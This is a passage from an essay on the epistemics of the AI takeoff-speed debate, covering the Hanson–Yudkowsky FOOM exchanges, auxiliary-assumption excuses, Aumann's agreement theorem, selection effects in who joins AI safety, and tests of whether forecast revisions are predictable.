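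The study has some weaknesses. Language models did the classifying, though two people checked the arguments of thirty speakers. Podcast guests may also give reasons other than the ones that convinced them. They often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of those values. However, Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 study reached a similar conclusion by a very different method, after weeks of direct argument between opponents.

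### Evidence that both views predicted

Sometimes even a striking result gives no reason to favour one side over the other, because both expected it. For example, AI had a modest effect on productivity in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this because they think organisations change slowly, and the AI Futures Project expected it because it thought AI companies would automate their own research first. Both can feel confirmed by the result.

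In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, LessWrong readers tried to score the 2008 debate. One thought that Yudkowsky or Hanson had been "clearly super wrong" on a few questions, but wanted to postpone judgment on most of the others because the decisive period hadn't arrived. That is reasonable, because the theory is about what happens after AI takes over its own development. For the same reason, Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet, and the best near-term question in the 2023 study would have narrowed the gap between the two sides by only about 5% on average.

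If nothing that happens before takeoff can count against a view, nothing can count in its favour before then either. Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. To be consistent, he would have to accept that a disappointing result, such as a Go program that needed human games to reach the top, would have been evidence against it.

In 2013 Hanson wrote that until people saw "substantial AI self-growth", they should mostly think about it with concepts that economists had already tested on other kinds of growth. METR now attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. By Hanson's rule, measurements of AI research should start to count for more, and the arrivals of farming and industry should count for less. He could answer that a doubled pace, with people still in charge, isn't substantial self-growth, but then it would help if he specified what would qualify.

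### Excuses, good and bad

A prediction normally rests on a person's main view and some side assumptions, so when it fails, the person can blame either. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, who thought AI systems mostly lacked knowledge, Yudkowsky brought up Cyc, Lenat's huge store of common-sense facts. He argued that if Hanson was right, Cyc should have taken off, but after fifteen years it hadn't. Yudkowsky called this "an iota of evidence" against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that nobody had known how much knowledge was enough, and that Cyc apparently didn't have enough yet. He soon added that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

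Whether this is a fair reply depends on what Hanson thought beforehand. Suppose someone is 80% sure that knowledge is what matters (the main view) but only 30% sure that Cyc has enough of the right kind (the side assumption), and that Cyc will succeed only if both are true. When Cyc fails, their confidence in the main view should drop only to 74%, while their confidence in the side assumption should drop to 8%. If they had been 90% sure of the side assumption, the same failure should have lowered their confidence in the main view to 29%. Blaming the side assumption is therefore reasonable if they already doubted it, but not if they were confident in it before the test and found doubts only afterwards.

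Hanson's view may still be partly right, even though he defended it with an excuse. Language models later gave that excuse some support, because they learned from far more text than Lenat's team could ever have written out as rules.

Sceptics now often use the side assumption that benchmarks aren't real work. This has independent support: METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. But it doesn't apply to the mathematical results of 2026, because mathematicians posed those problems to get the answers, and most had been open for a long time. To accept these results without changing their view, sceptics need a different assumption, such as that AI excels only where a computer can check the answer.

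This assumption is a good one because it gives a reason for the difference and can be tested. If it's true, AI should remain much worse at judgments such as which research project should get a laboratory's chips. If sceptics record that prediction now, later evidence could show that they were wrong.

People who expect a sudden jump can also explain gradual progress by saying that the real jump comes later. Byrnes says this because he expects the jump to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built. But without a date, or an event that would show the jump isn't coming, this assumption fits any amount of gradual progress. The AI Futures Project did better by publishing the shortfall and revising its dates when events in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario.

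### Words and numbers with several meanings

"Foom" has referred to very different lengths of time. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote, in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, that a process lasting two years would still be "a local foom". In 2013 Hanson was still using a weekend as his example of what Yudkowsky meant. An argument that experiments take weeks to run would rule out a weekend foom but not a two-year one, so each man could reasonably think that the argument supported his side.

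The same thing happened in a later exchange on LessWrong. A critic of sudden takeoffs thought it would be nearly impossible to overcome all the obstacles, such as energy, capital and regulation, within hours or days, however intelligent an AI was. A defender of fast takeoff replied that they didn't expect takeoff within hours or days either. They expected a little over three years between AI that does 20% of research and AI that does all of it, and then less than six months to superintelligence. The critic still thought it would take longer, but their views were much closer than either had supposed.

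Probabilities can be just as ambiguous. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Going by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the one in six Belief and the four in six Plausibility. People who say "probability" may mean any of these three values.

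He shows that a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person who puts it at 25% could agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is. Both might think that 0.05% of everything they would need to know points to catastrophe. If the sceptic thinks that 49.95% points the other way, the sceptic's probability is 0.05 out of 50, or 0.1%. If the worried person thinks that only 0.15% points the other way, their probability is 0.05 out of 0.2, or 25%. They would disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much is unknown.

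This probably isn't what happened in the 2023 study, although it is possible. An estimate of 25% that rested on so little would be unstable. If one more percentage point of the unknown turned out to favour catastrophe, the estimate would jump to 88%, and if it turned out to count against catastrophe, the estimate would fall to 4%. But the worried group's median moved only from 25% to 20% in eight weeks. Lohn also notes that the groups differed in substance, because the worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

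Ambiguity could explain a larger share of a smaller gap. Erdil gave a software explosion a 10–20% chance and said the evidence wasn't good enough for a higher number. That figure sounds a little like a rating of how strong the evidence is, rather than a probability. Such a rating is lower than the probability whenever much is unknown.

### Reports that outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative, so most people have to decide how far to trust METR. That decision depends partly on what they already believe.

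Suppose two readers both think there's a 50% chance that an evaluator is reliable. A reliable evaluator reports an acceleration only if there is one, and an unreliable one reports an acceleration half the time, whatever the truth. Before the report, a believer gives the acceleration an 80% chance and a doubter gives it 5%. The evaluator then reports an acceleration:

| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
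| Belief in the acceleration | 80% to 92% | 5% to 14% |
| Trust in the evaluator | 50% to 62% | 50% to 9% |
| Strength of the evaluator's next report, on a new question | 4.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

Neither reader has made a mistake, because a claim that seems very unlikely is a reason to trust its source less. But from now on this evaluator's findings will hardly change the doubter's mind, even though both readers trusted the evaluator equally at the start.

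Normally the doubter could check the data and regain some trust, but not when the data is secret. Naam, for example, had to rely mostly on data from OpenAI and Google for his essay, so people at Anthropic could have good reasons for disagreeing with him that he can't see.

### Aumann's theorem

All these explanations have a problem. Even if you can't see someone's evidence, you can see their opinion, which tells you something about the evidence if they reason well. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people must hold the same opinion, even if their evidence differs, when they reason by Bayes' rule, have the same prior, and have common knowledge of each other's current opinions. Having the same prior means that they would believe the same things if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

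Cowen and Hanson (2004) explain this in *Are Disagreements Honest?* with the example of two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speeding away. They tell each other how old they think the car is, revise their estimates, and repeat this until neither estimate changes. Suppose John ends at five years and Mary at three, and both know these are their final estimates.

A third person might have the same prior as John and Mary but know only that their conversation ended with John estimating five years and Mary three. John might have reached five for many different reasons, such as a clear view or a good knowledge of cars. In every such case, five is the best estimate given what he knows, so the third person should also estimate five. By the same reasoning about Mary, they should estimate three. They can't estimate both, so a conversation between two people like John and Mary can't end with different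 estimates.

The result is robust. John and Mary don't need to know each other's exact estimates, only that his is at least as high as hers. If they have slight doubts about each other's honesty, their estimates can differ only slightly. They can even have many biases, as long as some part of them tries to correct for those biases.

The result depends on the common prior, and people disagree about whether rational people must share one. The economist Stephen Morris (1995) asked why other economists accept that people's preferences are personal but not that their probabilities are. If priors can differ freely, Hanson and Yudkowsky could disagree forever without either making a mistake.

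Hanson and Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason, think this excuses people too easily. Most people seem to start out believing that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Combined with chance differences in what people first hear about a subject, such a belief could keep them disagreeing indefinitely. Yet people object when others favour themselves in this way, so Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest. They mean that people break a rule they expect others to follow, not that they lie.

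Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that you have no reason to trust your prior more than your opponent's unless you have some reason to think that whatever produced yours was better at tracking the truth. Journals rejected the paper eight times, and in a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson counted only 17 citations in twelve years.

Both sides of the takeoff debate can answer Hanson's question. An economist can say that economists have studied growth for generations, and an AI researcher can say that they know how the models work. But John and Mary should also be able to agree on which background is the better guide. The theorem therefore makes "we just have different priors" an unsatisfying way to end the argument, though it doesn't show that either side is wrong about takeoff. If Erdil and Kokotajlo each consider the other about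 as well informed and sensible as himself, each should move some way towards the other's number.

### How Hanson and Yudkowsky explained their failure

In 2004, Cowen and Hanson thanked Yudkowsky for his comments on their paper, so Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew about this result four years before they started arguing about AI.

On 7 December 2008, near the end of their debate, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one project could leave the others behind. He thought this depended on how many powerful insights into the design of minds remained to be found. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. He asked what Yudkowsky knew that others didn't and, if he had such clues, why he couldn't share them.

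Yudkowsky replied the next day that the hard part was for each person to find the true sources of his own beliefs. He had struggled to work out why he himself believed that AI depends on a few large insights. He guessed that they disagreed because Hanson filled his models with "little black boxes" that behaved like cheaper humans, while he looked inside the boxes, at minds that people could speed up, enlarge or redesign. Hanson had objected to "unvetted abstractions", concepts that no research community had tested on real problems. Yudkowsky suspected that this wasn't Hanson's real objection, since Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers was untested too.

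The two explanations fit together fairly well. Hanson trusted patterns from past growth and Yudkowsky trusted reasoning about how minds work, so they gave the same observation different weight. Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis", in which people keep returning to their favourite comparison. Hanson said he used past transitions only as a weak guide, and that it was better to start from concepts that had worked elsewhere than from new ones. They disagree mostly about method, and neither method is unreasonable.

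Hanson and Yudkowsky also explained each other's views as bias, although Hanson had warned against this. Econlib (2007) quotes him as saying that each side in a controversy needs a theory of why the other is biased, because observers would otherwise wonder why they should pick a side, and that people aren't critical enough of these theories. *In bias, meta is max* (Hanson, 2008) cites a finding that people who know more about biases are quicker to blame a disagreement on the other person's bias. Six months later, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky's scenario flattered would-be Einsteins. Yudkowsky remarked on the "distinctly economic zeitgeist" of Hanson's view. A reader of MinibearRex's rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2012) noticed that both men kept doing this and that it hadn't helped "even a little".

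Some of the charges may still have been true. The LessWrong essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* describes experiments in which people worked harder to attack arguments they disliked than arguments they liked. Knowledgeable people did this more because they had more material for counterarguments. Yudkowsky may have shown bias in the takeoff debate when he apparently misremembered the forecasts for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, since the error made the result look worse for people who expected smooth progress.

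Rigid thinking doesn't explain the whole dispute. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested how far 6,181 Americans changed their minds when shown evidence about politics. People with extreme views changed theirs only very slightly less than others did. AI isn't party politics, but extreme views about takeoff seem unlikely to be a much stronger sign that someone can't learn from evidence.

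### Who joins and whom they trust

Suppose 1,000 people read the case for a sudden takeoff, 50 find it convincing, and 20 of those go to work on AI safety. If nobody else joins the field, a survey of its members will show that everyone is convinced, although 95% of the readers weren't. Agreement within such a field is therefore weak evidence for a sudden takeoff, even if every member reasons perfectly. The amount of detailed criticism also understates how many people doubt the idea, because an economist who finds it silly will rarely spend a year writing a rebuttal.

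The critic in the LessWrong exchange about energy and regulation thought that voting made this worse. They suggested that the forum had sided with Yudkowsky partly because people who doubted him got heavily downvoted, as had just happened to the critic. The person defending fast takeoff agreed that selection tilts the forum toward Yudkowsky, but thought the main reason was that Hanson's position had come to look less plausible as AI advanced. They also pointed out that the critic had received plenty of upvotes as well as disagreement votes. LessWrong records the two separately, so readers had apparently valued the contribution while rejecting its conclusion.

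That is a good answer about one comment but a much weaker one about the forum, because votes on the people who still post don't measure how many stopped posting or never began. Nobody in the exchange offered figures on that.

Trust can go wrong in a similar way. In the comments on *The Rhythm of Disagreement* (2008), Hanson told Yudkowsky that his pattern of trust looked "tribal" because he lowered his opinion of people who disagreed with him on certain topics, but took disagreement seriously when it came from people who had already agreed with him on important topics. Yudkowsky admitted that the method was "incestuous", but asked how else he could choose whom to trust, if not by how well they had handled other questions. He had a point, since everybody has to do something like this, but it means that two people with different starting views will defer to different experts.

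In 2011, Hanson cited a consensus among senior AI researchers, including a panel of their professional association, that an AI explosion was implausible. Yudkowsky said he could name researchers who agreed with him and would like to see a poll. He also said the most senior people in AI were often those who had spent the longest failing to build it.

Deference also makes evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose three well-known people each announce that they now think a fast takeoff is more likely, and each announcement seems to double the odds of one. If they had separate evidence, someone who started at 20% should move to 67%. If all three were reacting to the same report, their announcements together only double the odds, and that person should move to 33%. This was a risk in November 2026, when several people changed their forecasts within two weeks of METR's assessment.

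One remedy is for forecasters to publish two numbers, one from their own reasoning and one adjusted for what others think. A commenter on *Ingroup Deference* objects that the adjusted number isn't the "right" one and that people should very rarely use it to make decisions. That seems too strong for decisions that affect everybody. But a reader who wants to combine several people's opinions needs the unadjusted numbers, because combining the adjusted ones would count the same opinions several times.

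### Can you predict the next revision?

One test can catch faulty updating without settling who is right about takeoff. Someone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. If they update properly, their probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is. Other people therefore shouldn't be able to predict from someone's past revisions which way, on average, the next one will go.

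Expected changes in confidence only have to cancel out on average. Someone who is 20% confident might have a 70% chance of rising to 25% if they also have a 30% chance of falling to about 8%. A person who expects a sudden jump should become slightly less confident in most quiet years and far more confident in a rare dramatic one. So a run of small changes in the same direction isn't a mistake if a large change in the other direction remains possible.

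The test also applies to arguments. In another Econlib post, a colleague of Hanson's points out that an argument for a claim should make you less confident in the claim if it is less convincing than you expected. Many people treat every valid argument for their side as a reason to be more confident, so hearing more such arguments can only make them surer.

Forecasts of when AI would win an Olympiad gold medal look bad on this test. Between 2021 and 2024, the median forecast moved 17 years earlier, and the 2024 median was still a year too late. A forecaster who noticed the pattern halfway through should have moved the rest of the way at once. These forecasts are about timelines, though, and nobody has a comparable series for takeoff speed.

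The AI Futures Project does better. It moved its dates later after 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time, so this isn't yet a reason for suspicion, but it would be if the next four revisions also moved the dates earlier. Revisions would be easier to judge if forecasters tracked the probability of an event by a fixed date, because a median date has to move later as time passes without the event happening.

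Cowen and Hanson describe a stricter version for two people in conversation. Once Mary has told John her estimate, she shouldn't be able to predict whether his next one will be higher or lower than hers. Almost everyone in the takeoff debate fails this test. Kokotajlo could confidently predict that Erdil's next estimate will be lower than his own, and the worried group in the 2023 study could have predicted the same of every sceptic. By this standard, at least one person in each pair isn't using all the information in the other's opinion, unless the two have different priors.

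The philosopher Kevin Dorst doubts that the test always reveals faulty reasoning. In *Rational Polarization*, he accepts that people drift apart in predictable ways but denies that this makes them irrational, which means rejecting some standard Bayesian assumptions. If he is right, a forecaster whose views shift predictably might still be reasoning well. The pattern would then be a reason to ask what causes it and whether the forecaster would defend the same pattern in an opponent.

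The test needs a series of dated numerical forecasts, and few people in this dispute have published one. Kokotajlo and Lifland have, so anyone can count how often they changed their forecasts and in which direction. Hanson seems not to have published such a series, and Narayanan mostly doesn't give numbers. It would be unfair to think worse of forecasters because publishing their forecasts made their errors visible.
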